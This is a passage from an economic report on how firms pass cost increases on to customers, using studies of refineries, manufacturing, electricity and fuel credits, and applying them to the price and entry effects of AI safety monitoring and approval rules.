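| None | – | – | – | – | $16.00 |
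| One | $0.20 | $1.60 | $0.40 | $10.24 | $17.64 |
| Two | $0.40 | $1.20 | $0.80 | $11.56 | $19.36 |
| Three | $0.60 | $0.80 | $1.20 | $12.96 | $21.16 |
| All four | $0.80 | $0.40 | – | $14.44 | – |

By the first equation, a firm's profit in millions of dollars is the square of its margin in dollars. When one firm bears the cost alone, its margin falls from $4.00 to $3.20 and its profit falls from $16.00 million to $10.24 million. This $5.76 million loss is $1.60 per unit, based on the average of its sales before and after the cost, 3.6 million units. The loss per unit exceeds the $1 cost because the firm also loses business to its three rivals, which now sell 4.2 million units each instead of 4.0 million. Together the rivals gain $4.92 million, so most of the profit the firm loses goes to them.

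An exempt firm does best when all its rivals face the cost. When the rule covers three of four firms, the exempt firm gains $1.20 on each unit it sells. If the rule extends to that firm, it loses $0.40 a unit instead, and the other three firms' loss falls from $0.80 to $0.40 a unit. Customers pay more each time the rule covers another firm.

The same algebra works for any number of equal firms. If there are n firms and k of them bear the cost, the price rises by k/(n + 1) for each $1 of cost. With 19 firms, it would rise by 5 cents if one firm bore the cost and by 95 cents if all of them did. The gap between these two increases widens as the number of firms grows.

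A researcher can easily measure one of these rates and mistake it for the other. A natural way to study a cost increase is to compare the firm that faces it with rivals that don't. In the example, the cost raises all four firms' prices by 20 cents, to $9.20, so this comparison would wrongly suggest that it had no effect on prices.

### Oil refineries

Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017), in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, measured both pass-through rates in oil refining. They used confidential government data on every American firm that owned a refinery between 2004 and 2015. The data include what each firm paid for crude oil, which makes up over 90% of a refinery's variable costs, and what it charged for fuel in each state.

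The fracking boom lowered costs for some refineries and not others. American oil production nearly doubled between 2008 and 2015, but a 1977 ban kept most of the crude from leaving the country. From 2010 to 2015, American crude sold for about $12 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark. Refineries in the Midwest and the Rocky Mountains benefited most because few pipelines could carry the new oil elsewhere. Even within a region, refineries built for heavy crude could not easily switch to the light crude that fracking produced. As a result, one refinery's costs could fall sharply while those of a neighbour making identical fuel hardly changed.

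When a single refiner's crude oil cost rose by $1, its price rose by only about 5 to 7 cents, but when the cost rose by the same amount for every refiner, American and foreign, the price rose by about 95 cents.

Muehlegger and Sweeney then used their estimates to simulate a tax of $51 a ton on refineries' carbon emissions. The tax would cost refineries an average of $1.43 per barrel processed.

| Who pays the tax | Price rise per barrel | Share that buyers pay |
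|---|---|---|
| One refinery | $0.08 | 6% |
| The refinery and its regional rivals | $0.38 | 26% |
| All US refineries | $0.46 | 32% |
| All US refineries, with an equal charge on imports | $1.37 | 96% |

The largest jump comes from charging imports, known as a border adjustment. Without it, foreign fuel limits how much American refiners can raise their prices. A single refinery would have to absorb $1.35 a barrel, about 45% of refiners' average margin of $2.98 a barrel in 2004–2009.

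A carbon tax on the whole industry would still affect refineries differently. The cleanest tenth would pay less than $1 a barrel and the dirtiest tenth more than $2. Even with the border adjustment, 55% of refineries would recover less than their full tax. The other 45%, which compete with dirtier rivals, would raise their prices by more than the tax. Muehlegger and Sweeney suggest that these differences may partly explain why industry groups oppose carbon pricing even though consumers would pay most of it.

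The near-zero estimate is more reliable than the 96% estimate. About two-thirds of the 96% comes from the relationship between American fuel prices and the Brent price, which the study uses as a proxy for foreign refiners' costs. Strong world demand for fuel can raise both prices, and the study's controls for local demand may not fully remove that effect.

### Six manufacturing industries

Ganapati, Shapiro and Walker (2020), in *Energy Cost Pass-Through in US Manufacturing*, studied American plants making boxes, bread, cement, concrete, gasoline and plywood between 1972 and 1997. They had census records of each plant's prices and spending but not its marginal cost, so they estimated it. They first estimated how much a plant's output grows when it uses more materials, then divided that by the share of its revenue spent on materials to get the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost. A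 plant with a price of $115 and a markup of 1.15 has a marginal cost of $100.

They also needed cost changes that did not come from changes in demand for the plant's product, so they used changes in national fuel prices, which affect some plants more than others. When natural gas becomes more expensive, for example, electricity costs rise most in states that generate much of their power from gas. One version of the analysis used these differences between states, and another used differences between industries in the fuels they burn. Economists call such outside sources of variation instruments.

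On average, prices rose by about 70 cents for each $1 increase in marginal cost. The state instrument gave 71 to 83 cents and the industry instrument about 59 cents. Results for the individual industries varied much more:

| Industry | Price rise per $1 of marginal cost | Consumers' share of the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | $1.44 | 63% |
| Bread | $0.68 | 43% |
| Cement | $1.81 | 46% |
| Concrete | $0.78 | 58% |
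| Gasoline | $0.32 | 31% |
| Plywood | $1.07 | 64% |

Ganapati and colleagues conclude that consumers bore between 25% and 75% of the burden. Box makers raised their prices by more than their costs rose, but they still bore 37% of the burden because they lost profitable sales.

The figures for individual industries are rough. The instruments predicted costs only weakly for bread and gasoline. For cement, the estimated markup and demand elasticity imply a θ of about 1.65, but even a monopoly has a θ of only 1, so the 46% deserves little weight. Ganapati and colleagues warn against applying their exact numbers to present-day policies. They studied fuel prices rather than regulation, and only in a few industries with fairly uniform products. Their theory covers variable but not fixed costs, and their estimates describe the short to medium run.

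The state instrument also measures something between an own cost and a shared cost, because it captures increases that a plant shares with others in its state but not with competitors elsewhere. For gasoline, the resulting estimate of 32 cents is close to the 26 cents that Muehlegger and Sweeney found for a cost shared with regional rivals.

### Carbon permits in Spanish electricity

The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005, and power plants have since had to surrender a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In *Pass-through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets*, Fabra and Reguant (2013) studied how this requirement affected wholesale electricity prices in Spain between January 2004 and February 2006. Spanish generators bid in a daily auction for each hour of the following day, and all the winners in a given hour receive the same price. The bids show which plant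 set that price, and the plant's emissions rate shows its carbon cost.

Comparing electricity prices with carbon costs makes it look as if higher carbon costs reduce prices. This is because coal plants emit nearly three times as much per unit of electricity as modern gas plants, and they tend to set the price at night, when demand is low and electricity is cheap. Fabra and Reguant avoided this problem by using only the changes in carbon cost that came from the European permit price, over which Spanish generators had little influence.

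Researchers found that the electricity price rose by 77 to 86 cents for each €1 of carbon cost. Generators passed on about 100% of the cost during the day and roughly 60% at night, when they may bid below cost to avoid shutting a plant down and restarting it. These rates were high partly because the main generators faced similar cost increases, buyers hardly reduced their purchases when the price rose, and generators could change their bids every day.

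The generators had received almost all their permits free, but they could have sold any they didn't use, so they treated each permit as a cost at its market price and recovered most of that price from buyers. UC3M's *Emission Costs in Electricity Markets*, a summary from Fabra's university in Madrid, puts the resulting windfall at 80% of the emissions costs. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants needed no permits but also received the higher electricity price, like the exempt firm in the four-firm example. Spain's government later taxed the windfall profits, which led to a long court case.

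### Credits for renewable fuel

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers to submit credits, called RINs, in proportion to the gasoline and diesel they sell for road use. The price of the main type of credit rose from under 10 cents in early 2013 to $1.40 that summer, then fell below 30 cents by late autumn. At the peak, the requirement cost about 14 cents per gallon of fuel. The requirement applied to every refiner and importer, so it was a shared cost.

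Jet fuel is chemically similar to diesel, but refiners need no credits for it. If refiners pass on the cost of the credits for diesel, the gap between the two prices should widen by that amount. In *The Pass-Through of RIN Prices to Wholesale and Retail Fuels*, Knittel, Meiselman and Stock (2017) examined six wholesale price gaps of this kind and estimated a combined pass-through rate of 1.00, with a standard error of 0.11. Prices adjusted within two business days.

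*Industry Compliance Costs Under the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2020) notes that refiners could lose the profit on fuel they would otherwise have sold.

Further down the supply chain, sellers could keep the value of the credits or share it with buyers. A company that blends ethanol into gasoline obtains a credit it can sell, and strong competition would force it to cut its fuel price by the credit's value. Pouliot, Smith and Stock (2017), in *RIN Pass-Through at Gasoline Terminals*, estimated that sellers at fuel terminals passed on 63% of this value for branded fuel and 92% for unbranded fuel, though both estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with 100%. In eastern cities, the rates were only 38% and 50%, which they attribute to a lack of competition.

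Drivers who bought E85, a fuel containing up to 83% ethanol, also received only part of the subsidy for it. Lade and Bushnell (2019), in *Fuel Subsidy Pass-Through and Market Structure*, studied more than 450 filling stations and found that half to three-quarters of the subsidy reached customers after six to eight weeks. Knittel and colleagues had found that the subsidy had almost no effect on national E85 prices.

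### Why the estimates differ

Coverage explains the widest gap, between the refinery estimates, because those estimates are for the same firms, product and period. It cannot explain why a benefit available to every fuel blender reached customers almost fully in the Midwest but only partly in the East. Local competition is a more likely reason. The speed of adjustment also matters, since a study that looked at E85 prices after two weeks would miss much of the eventual change.

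The Spanish result also shows that counting covered firms or plants can be misleading. Carbon-free plants generated about half of Spain's electricity, yet the price rose by most of the carbon cost. Plants that burned fuel often set the price, and a nuclear plant already running near full capacity could not produce more to undercut them.

Suppose that in the four-firm example, three firms bear the $1 cost and the exempt firm cannot sell more than its original 4.0 million units. The price then rises by $0.75 instead of $0.60, and the covered firms lose $0.50 a unit instead of $0.80. An exempt rival hurts covered firms most when it can expand, so an AI developer exempt from a safety law may be less of a threat to the others if it has no spare chips.

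### A developer acting alone and a common rule

All the estimates come from other industries, so the consequences for AI are inferred from these studies and the theory. The monitoring model from the previous section adds 10 cents to the cost of a million tokens. In a market like the four-firm example, a developer that adopted it alone would lose 16 cents per million tokens, while each rival would gain 4 cents. The price would rise by only 2 cents. If a law required all four developers to run the same monitoring, the price would rise by 8 cents and each developer would lose 4 cents.

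A developer that already monitors its model would therefore gain from such a law, because its loss would fall by three-quarters. Its rivals would go from gaining 4 cents to losing 4 cents, and customers would pay 6 cents more. So a developer's support for a rule that matches its existing practice is poor evidence that the rule would be cheap for everyone else.

Lost capability works similarly. Suppose one developer makes its model safer but worth 30 cents less per unit to every customer. It has to charge 24 cents less than before, and it loses 48 cents a unit while each rival gains 12 cents. If all four models lose 30 cents of value, each developer loses only 12 cents a unit.

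### How well the comparison fits AI

One refinery's gasoline is much like another's, but AI models differ in what they do well, and a customer may have built software around one of them. A developer that raises its price may therefore keep many of its customers. Muehlegger and Sweeney also analyse firms that sell different products and set their own prices. In their analysis, such a firm also passes on less of a cost it bears alone than of a cost all firms share, and the gap widens as the products become closer substitutes.

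A hypothetical market with two developers shows roughly how much each kind of cost raises prices. When a developer raises its price, a share d of the customers it loses go to its rival, and the rest stop buying. Developer 1's sales are q₁ = a − p₁ + d·p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and a is a constant, and developer 2's sales follow the same pattern. If each developer chooses its most profitable price given the other's, a $1 cost that only one developer bears raises that developer's price by 2/(4 − d²) dollars, and a $1 cost that both bear raises both prices by 1/(2 − d) dollars.

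| Lost customers who go to the rival | Own cost: developer's price rise | Own cost: its loss per unit | Own cost: rival's gain per unit | Shared cost: price rise | Shared cost: each developer's loss per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $0.53 | $0.93 | $0.27 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| 90% | $0.63 | $0.75 | $0.56 | $0.91 | $0.18 |

In this market, a developer that bears an extra cost alone recovers at least half of it through a higher price, compared with 5 to 7 cents per dollar for a refinery. The refinery estimate is therefore probably too low for an AI developer with a distinctive product. How much a common rule helps depends on whether customers see the models as substitutes. If no customer would switch between them, each developer is in effect a monopolist and loses the same amount whether or not its rival faces the cost.

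When products differ, the effect of an exemption also depends on which developer receives it. In the four-firm example, the effect is the same whichever firm is exempt. In a market with distinct products, exempting a developer of specialised medical models might hardly affect a company that sells coding assistants, but that company could lose many customers if another coding assistant were exempt.

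A bigger problem for the comparison is that crude oil, energy, carbon permits and fuel credits are costs that rise with a firm's sales, while current AI laws mainly impose fixed costs, which give developers no reason to raise their prices. If each of four developers must pay $1 million for an audit, each loses $1 million, just as it would if it were the only one paying. A common rule prevents rivals from avoiding the cost, but it doesn't help any developer recover it. The pass-through estimates are therefore relevant to monitoring and filtering, but of little relevance to most of what the laws now require.

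AI products also change much faster than the ones in these studies. A gallon of gasoline in 2015 was nearly the same product as in 2004, so economists could follow its price for years. Developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may be cheaper to run and more capable. Suppose a developer would have cut its price from $10 to $7 with its next model but cuts it only to $7.08 because of monitoring. Customers bear 8 cents of the cost even though the price has fallen by 29 percent. The developer could also keep the price at $7 and tighten its usage limits, and the cost would not appear in the price.

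## Whether frontier developers can raise their prices

Monitoring adds to the cost of each answer, which gives a developer a reason to raise its prices. How far it can raise them depends on how easily customers could leave and whether it has spare computing capacity. Nobody has yet measured how much of a safety cost AI developers pass on to customers, but indirect evidence suggests that they could recover much of a monitoring cost that they all bear. Customers might see tighter usage limits or a smaller price cut instead of a price increase.

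### Prices and competitors in late 2026

Developers sell access to their models in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee to use a model up to some limit. Businesses that build a model into their own software usually pay by the token, with one price for the text they send (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output).

| Model | Developer | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
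|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | $2 | $10 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 at 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so that both companies' top models had the same standard input and output prices (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026), though OpenAI may have chosen its price before Anthropic's launch. The main price difference was for cached input, text that a customer sends repeatedly, for which OpenAI charged 40 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 20 cents.

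Estimates of the number of competitors differ. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers at the frontier of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and that developers typically stay there for only a few months. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive sellers of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private.

A customer with a particular task may have fewer real alternatives. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects software developers to hundreds of models. In categories such as programming, health and marketing, usage was about as concentrated as it would be if two or three equal firms shared the market. In the linear Cournot model described earlier, a $1 cost that all firms share raises the price by 67 cents with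 two firms, 75 cents with three and 89 cents with eight. If that model is roughly right, customers would pay most of a shared cost whether there are two, three or eight firms.

### How customers respond to a price rise

The best estimate of how customers react to price comes from companies that host open-weight models. Several hosts may run the same model on their own chips at different prices, so a researcher can measure the effect of price without worrying that the more expensive model is better. Demirer and colleagues found that when a host raised its price by 1% relative to other hosts of the same model, its usage fell by about 1.1% (standard error 0.22).

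Customers can avoid one host's price rise by moving to another host. If every seller raises its price, they can only pay more or use less. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect market-wide demand to be substantially less elastic than their estimate. Customers would then pay a large share of a cost that all developers face, provided developers can adjust how much they supply.

The estimate has several weaknesses for this purpose. It covers no closed models, because their prices hardly vary between hosts. OpenRouter's software chooses a host for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response is automatic. The estimate also measures reactions to daily price changes, which are probably smaller than reactions over several months. A host that permanently faced an elasticity of 1.1 would earn the most by charging about ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe in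 a market where more than 20 hosts sometimes offer the same model.

A small price rise would hardly matter to many businesses. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee on AI in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. If all of that went on model access and prices rose by 2.5%, firms would pay about $52 more per employee per year. Few would redesign their software to avoid that, although a company whose main product runs on a model would care much more.

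The evidence on switching is mixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an early study of OpenRouter, found that apps commonly used several models at once. Later work by Demirer and colleagues, which supersedes that study, added data on firms that use Microsoft's Azure cloud. More than half of those firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one model. The two findings are compatible, since an app may serve many users who prefer different models.

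A firm that uses one model at a time can still switch to another. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter usage at some point in 2025. Customers appeared loyal when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February, since they moved to it mainly from the previous Sonnet and usage of rival models barely changed. But Forlini describes professionals as quick to change models over cost if performance holds up, and cites a report that OpenAI's coding product had gained ground on Anthropic's because of its lower prices.

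Experience with one developer's model can make it harder for a company to switch to another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, modelled a company that adapts a developer's model for its own users and gets better at this with experience. Some of what it learns is useless with another developer's model. When this effect is strong, the developer charges a low fee at first to encourage the company to build up experience, and earns the money back later.

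Their model also shows how a disclosure rule could raise prices without adding to marginal cost. If a law forces a developer to publish everything that helps others adapt its model, rivals' models may become easier to adapt too. The developer may then charge a high fee while it can instead of trying to keep the customer. Xu and colleagues studied the extreme case of full openness, and SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require much less. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a rule that adds only fixed costs leaves prices unchanged.

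Many businesses that buy tokens resell them as part of another product. A company that sells legal software, for example, pays the developer and charges law firms, so a cost can be split among all three. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modelled one developer that supplies two competing software companies. As computing costs fell, the developer and the final consumers gained, but the software companies' profits could fall because they competed harder on quality. A safeguard that made computing more expensive could therefore hurt the developer and consumers without hurting the software companies.

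### Open-weight models as a limit on prices

A developer of closed models cannot raise its price far if customers can get nearly the same service from an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached a given open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

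The gap changes with each release. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that when Kimi appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By early December, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A closed developer can thus charge extra for being ahead, but only if it keeps releasing better models.

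Open-weight models are also much cheaper on average. Demirer and colleagues estimated that in 2025 these models cost 87% to 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, and Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis also estimated a difference of about 90% in a 2026 version of the study. The gap can be narrower at the top of the market. Kimi launched at half the price of Opus 5.5 and a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, but at the same price as OpenAI's cheaper model at the time, GPT-6.1 Sol.

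Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter usage rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. Customers would be unlikely to pay several times more for closed models if they considered open-weight ones equivalent. Benchmarks may miss differences that customers care about, and some businesses may worry about privacy or want better support.

Customers with simple, repetitive work are the most likely to switch to cheaper models. OpenRouter users chose much less capable models for translation and role-play than for programming. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open-weight models will gain share in repetitive automation. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should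 AI be priced?* similarly concludes from theory that users who get little value from AI move to the cheap open model, users who get a lot stay with the closed developer, and that developer cuts its prices for those in between.

Competition from open-weight models affects the price of a closed model more than it affects how much of a shared cost the closed developer can pass on. Suppose an open-weight model costs $10 per million output tokens, and a software company thinks a closed model is worth $30 more. The closed developer can then charge up to $40. If monitoring costs the closed developer $1 but the open model's hosts nothing, the limit stays at $40 and the developer earns $1 less. If the hosts must also spend $1, and they compete so closely that they pass it on by charging $11, the closed developer can charge $41.

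In practice, customers differ in how much extra they would pay for a closed model. The developer could raise its price somewhat even if it alone bore the cost, because the customers who value its model most would stay. But the example shows why it matters so much whether requirements cover open-weight models. The state laws apply to the companies that train frontier models, so a company that only hosts a downloaded model has no duty under them to monitor its use.

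### When chips are scarce

Frontier developers often can't serve as many customers as they like at a given cost, although the analysis so far has assumed that a developer can. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic calls its computing capacity "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also disclosed that demand for computing had historically exceeded its available capacity.

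When a developer has a fixed number of chips, its ability to raise prices depends on whether a safeguard costs money or uses computing time. Suppose the developer charges the highest price at which customers will buy everything its chips can produce. A new rule then makes it pay an outside firm 10 cents to review each million tokens. It still has as many tokens to sell, and customers won't pay more for them, so raising the price would leave some chips idle. The 10 cents therefore comes out of the developer's margin.

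A monitoring model that runs on the developer's own chips leaves fewer tokens to sell. Suppose it takes 5% of the computing capacity that serves customers, and the developer sells 5% fewer tokens as a result. If the elasticity of demand is 2, the developer can raise its price by about 2.6% and still sell all the remaining tokens. It then sells 95% of the old quantity at about 102.6% of the old price, so its revenue falls by 2.5%. It still pays for all its chips, so all the lost revenue is lost profit. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the loss would be about $430 million a quarter.

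The elasticity of 2 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table shows the effect of diverting 5% of serving capacity at four elasticities, each of which stays constant as the price changes.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in revenue | Customers' loss, as a share of original revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10.8% | +5.3% | 10.5% |
| 1.1 | +4.8% | −0.5% | 4.7% |
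| 2 | +2.6% | −2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | +1.3% | −3.8% | 1.3% |

At an elasticity of 2, customers and the developer lose the same amount, while at 1.1, customers bear about nine-tenths of the loss. If market-wide demand has an elasticity below 1, which the OpenRouter evidence doesn't rule out, a rule that made every developer divert capacity would raise their combined revenue, much as a cartel gains when all its members produce less. A developer that diverted capacity alone would face far more elastic demand, because its customers could switch to rivals.

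The table assumes that the developer raises its price until demand matches supply. A developer that turns customers away or limits their usage has set its price below that level. It could raise the price to cover a cash cost without losing any sales. Whether it would depends on why it kept the price low.

The developer could also take the capacity from research. Gan calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing went to purposes other than serving paying customers. If serving customers took up the other 27%, 5% of serving capacity would be about 1.4% of the total. Taking it from research would leave today's prices unchanged, though customers would get better models a little later. However, Anthropic has warned that some of its leased infrastructure could suit it poorly if its needs change, so computing capacity may be less flexible than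 the quotation suggests.

The chip shortage also eases with time. Once the developer can buy more chips, monitoring becomes an ordinary addition to marginal cost, and the price again depends on competition.

### Costs that customers pay in quality

Safeguards can burden customers even when the list price does not rise. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI launched it with tighter cybersecurity safeguards that also restrict some legitimate security testing, as Newsroom America reported. Most customers got a cheaper and better model. Security testers also paid less, but may have had to use another tool for part of their work. Forlini notes that Anthropic's new models also block penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

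A safety filter that must read a whole request before the model responds could burden customers even if the developer charged nothing for it, because it delays the answer. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% longer wait before a model starts to answer reduced usage by about 1.3%, roughly the effect of a 1.2% price rise. Another of their specifications gives an effect more than twice as large.

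Some customers care far more about speed. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that is two to three times faster at twice the normal price, so anyone who buys it must value the extra speed at $10 or more per million output tokens. The speed might be worth that much in a coding assistant whose user is waiting at the screen, but not in a program that sorts documents overnight.

A developer may effectively raise the price of a subscription by lowering its usage limit. Suppose a $20 monthly plan allows 10 million tokens. If the developer moves 5% of its capacity to monitoring and cuts the limit to 9.5 million, the price per million tokens rises from $2.00 to $2.11 for a subscriber who uses the full allowance. A subscriber who uses 2 million tokens loses nothing, so the heaviest users bear the cost.

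When developers charge by the token, some safety costs pass to customers automatically. Many models produce reasoning tokens as they work toward an answer, and sellers charge for them. If a developer trains its model to spend longer considering whether a request is dangerous, the customer's bill rises while the price per token stays the same. The developer earns its usual margin on the extra tokens. If it runs a separate monitoring model, however, it has to raise its price to pass on that cost.

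For the same reason, the price of a finished task is a better guide than the price of a token. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, found that GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many of its test tasks as GPT-6 Astra while writing 34.5% fewer output tokens. Combined with the 20% price cut, that reduction would lower spending on output by about 48%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also told subscribers they could get more done within their usage limits. A safeguard that used up a tenth of these savings would be a cost to customers, but they would still be much better off than before.

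### How developers can pass on a cost while prices fall

AI prices have fallen so fast that even if developers passed on the full cost of safety requirements, the effect could be hard to see. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about a thousandth as much after two years. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tracked broad tiers of models and found a slower decline, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

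If monitoring added 5% to the price of an economy model, then at Du's rate the price would fall to any given level about 28 days later than without monitoring. The delay would be about 40 days for a mid-range model, and about five days at the thousandfold rate.

Developers' pricing habits make the cost even harder to detect. According to Demirer and colleagues, closed models tend to keep the same list price while they are on sale, and a new version often starts at its predecessor's price. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6.2 Sol the same prices as GPT-6.1 Sol. A new cost would therefore most likely affect prices at the next launch, when a developer might keep its old price instead of cutting it. A researcher who compared prices the week before and the week after a law took effect would probably find no change.

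A better test would compare versions of the same model that differ only in whether the rule applies. Sellers already price some versions differently. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens directly from OpenAI and through the standard services of Amazon and Microsoft, but $8.80 on some region-specific services, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). A similar surcharge for customers in a regulated state or country would be strong evidence that developers pass the cost of the rule on to customers. The comparison would be impossible if developers applied the same safeguards everywhere to avoid running two systems.

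### Customers, owners or investors

The case that customers pay is strongest for monitoring that every seller must carry out. Businesses spend a small part of their budgets on AI, a market-wide price rise does not seem to reduce demand much, and a rival with the same cost has no new reason to undercut. If developers needed extra chips to run the monitoring, they would want a higher price before buying them. This account would be wrong if, even after developers had released new models, a model sold under the rule had the same price, usage limits, speed and refusals as the same model sold where the rule did not apply.

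Developers' owners are more likely to bear fixed costs, costs that their rivals escape, and cash costs when chips are scarce. Competition from cheap open-weight models makes this more likely still if the companies hosting them are exempt from the safety requirements. Evidence that developers' profits held up after such a cost was imposed would refute this, provided nothing else, such as cheaper chips, explained it. A steady margin per token would not be enough, since sales may have fallen.

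Another possibility is that investors bear the cost for now. The Toulouse economists read current pricing as a sign that developers put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit, and Xu and colleagues explain why that could make sense when customers become less likely to leave over time. Such a developer might cover a safety cost with new investment for a few years, then raise its prices once customers depend on it.

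If that is what developers are doing, they should raise prices or tighten limits when funding becomes harder to get. The account would be wrong if they lost access to cheap capital and still left prices and limits unchanged, or if they passed on new costs promptly while investors were still eager to fund them.

A developer's existing owners may bear the loss from safety rules even when new investors' money covers it. If new investors expect the rules to reduce the developer's future profits by $1 billion, they will pay less for its shares, and the existing owners will have to give up a larger part of the company to raise the same amount. New investors lose only if the rules cost more than they expected, or if the developer never makes the price increases they expected.

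## One-off approval costs and the firms that never enter

A fixed cost falls on a developer's owners as long as the same firms stay in the market. But a firm that has not yet entered can avoid the cost by staying out, which leaves existing firms with less competition and lets them charge more. Customers can therefore end up paying for a one-off cost, even though the cost itself gave no existing seller a reason to raise its price. Evidence from medical devices, old drugs and cement suggests this happens. Complying with the AI laws now in force probably costs too little to keep many firms out, but a slow or expensive approval process could.

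### The decision to enter

A firm that has not yet paid for approval enters the market only if its expected profit covers the one-off cost:

a × V(n) ≥ F

Here F is everything the firm must spend before its first sale, a is its chance of approval, and V(n) is the profit it would then earn over the product's life as one of n firms. V falls as more firms share the market. It also falls the longer the firm waits for approval, so a slow process can deter entry even when the application is cheap.

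The four-firm market from earlier sections shows how this affects prices. In this example, each firm's profit in that market is everything it earns from one model, and approval is certain. With n firms, the price is 5 + 20/(n + 1) dollars and each firm's profit is 400/(n + 1)² million dollars. Developing a model costs $12 million, and a new law then adds an approval process that costs $5 million.

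| Firms in the market | Price | Profit before one-off costs (millions) | After $12 million for development | After $17 million for development and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | $10.00 | $25.00 | $13.00 | $8.00 |
| Four | $9.00 | $16.00 | $4.00 | −$1.00 |
| Five | $8.33 | $11.11 | −$0.89 | −$5.89 |

Without the approval process, four firms enter. Approval costs each firm $5 million, so a fourth firm would lose $1 million and only three enter. The price rises from $9 to $10, and customers lose $15.5 million. Each of the three firms earns $8 million after paying for approval, up from $4 million without the process.

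If approval cost $3 million instead, all four firms would still enter. The price would stay at $9 and the owners would bear the whole cost. Real firms differ in their costs and prospects, so the change is less abrupt. Even so, a small approval cost can have no effect on prices while a slightly larger one has a big effect.

The price increase may also come late. If all four firms have already developed their models when the law arrives, each will pay the extra $5 million to earn $16 million, and the price stays at $9. The fourth firm drops out only when it has to decide whether to develop another model. That could take decades in the cement industry, where a kiln can run that long, but AI developers often replace a model within months.

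### Research spending and the price of new drugs

Drug companies often defend high prices by pointing to the large cost of research. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* estimates a median cost of $708 million for 38 drugs approved in the United States in 2019. Median direct spending on the drug itself was only $150 million. Most of the difference was spending on other products that failed.

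If sunk costs don't affect prices, a drug should not sell for more because it cost more to develop. Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, tested this on 60 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2009 and 2018. They found almost no correlation between research spending and list price at launch (−0.02, where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match). For the 20 drugs with data on prices after discounts, the correlation was 0.08.

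Wouters and colleagues conclude that drug companies charge what the market will bear. For example, drugs for rare diseases cost about 17 times as much as other drugs in one version of their analysis, which adjusted for type of treatment.

The result fits the theory, but the study did not measure how a price responds when a cost changes, so it is not an estimate of pass-through. The sample is small. Companies also struggle to separate spending on one drug from earlier research that contributed to it, and the resulting errors would hide a weak relationship. More importantly, the study covers only drugs that reached the market, so it cannot show whether cheaper research would have led to more competing drugs and therefore lower prices.

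### What happened when device approval became easier

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. High-risk devices in Class III generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs a firm $75 million on average. For Class II, a firm typically has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, which costs $24 million and delays sales by ten months. These averages come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities.

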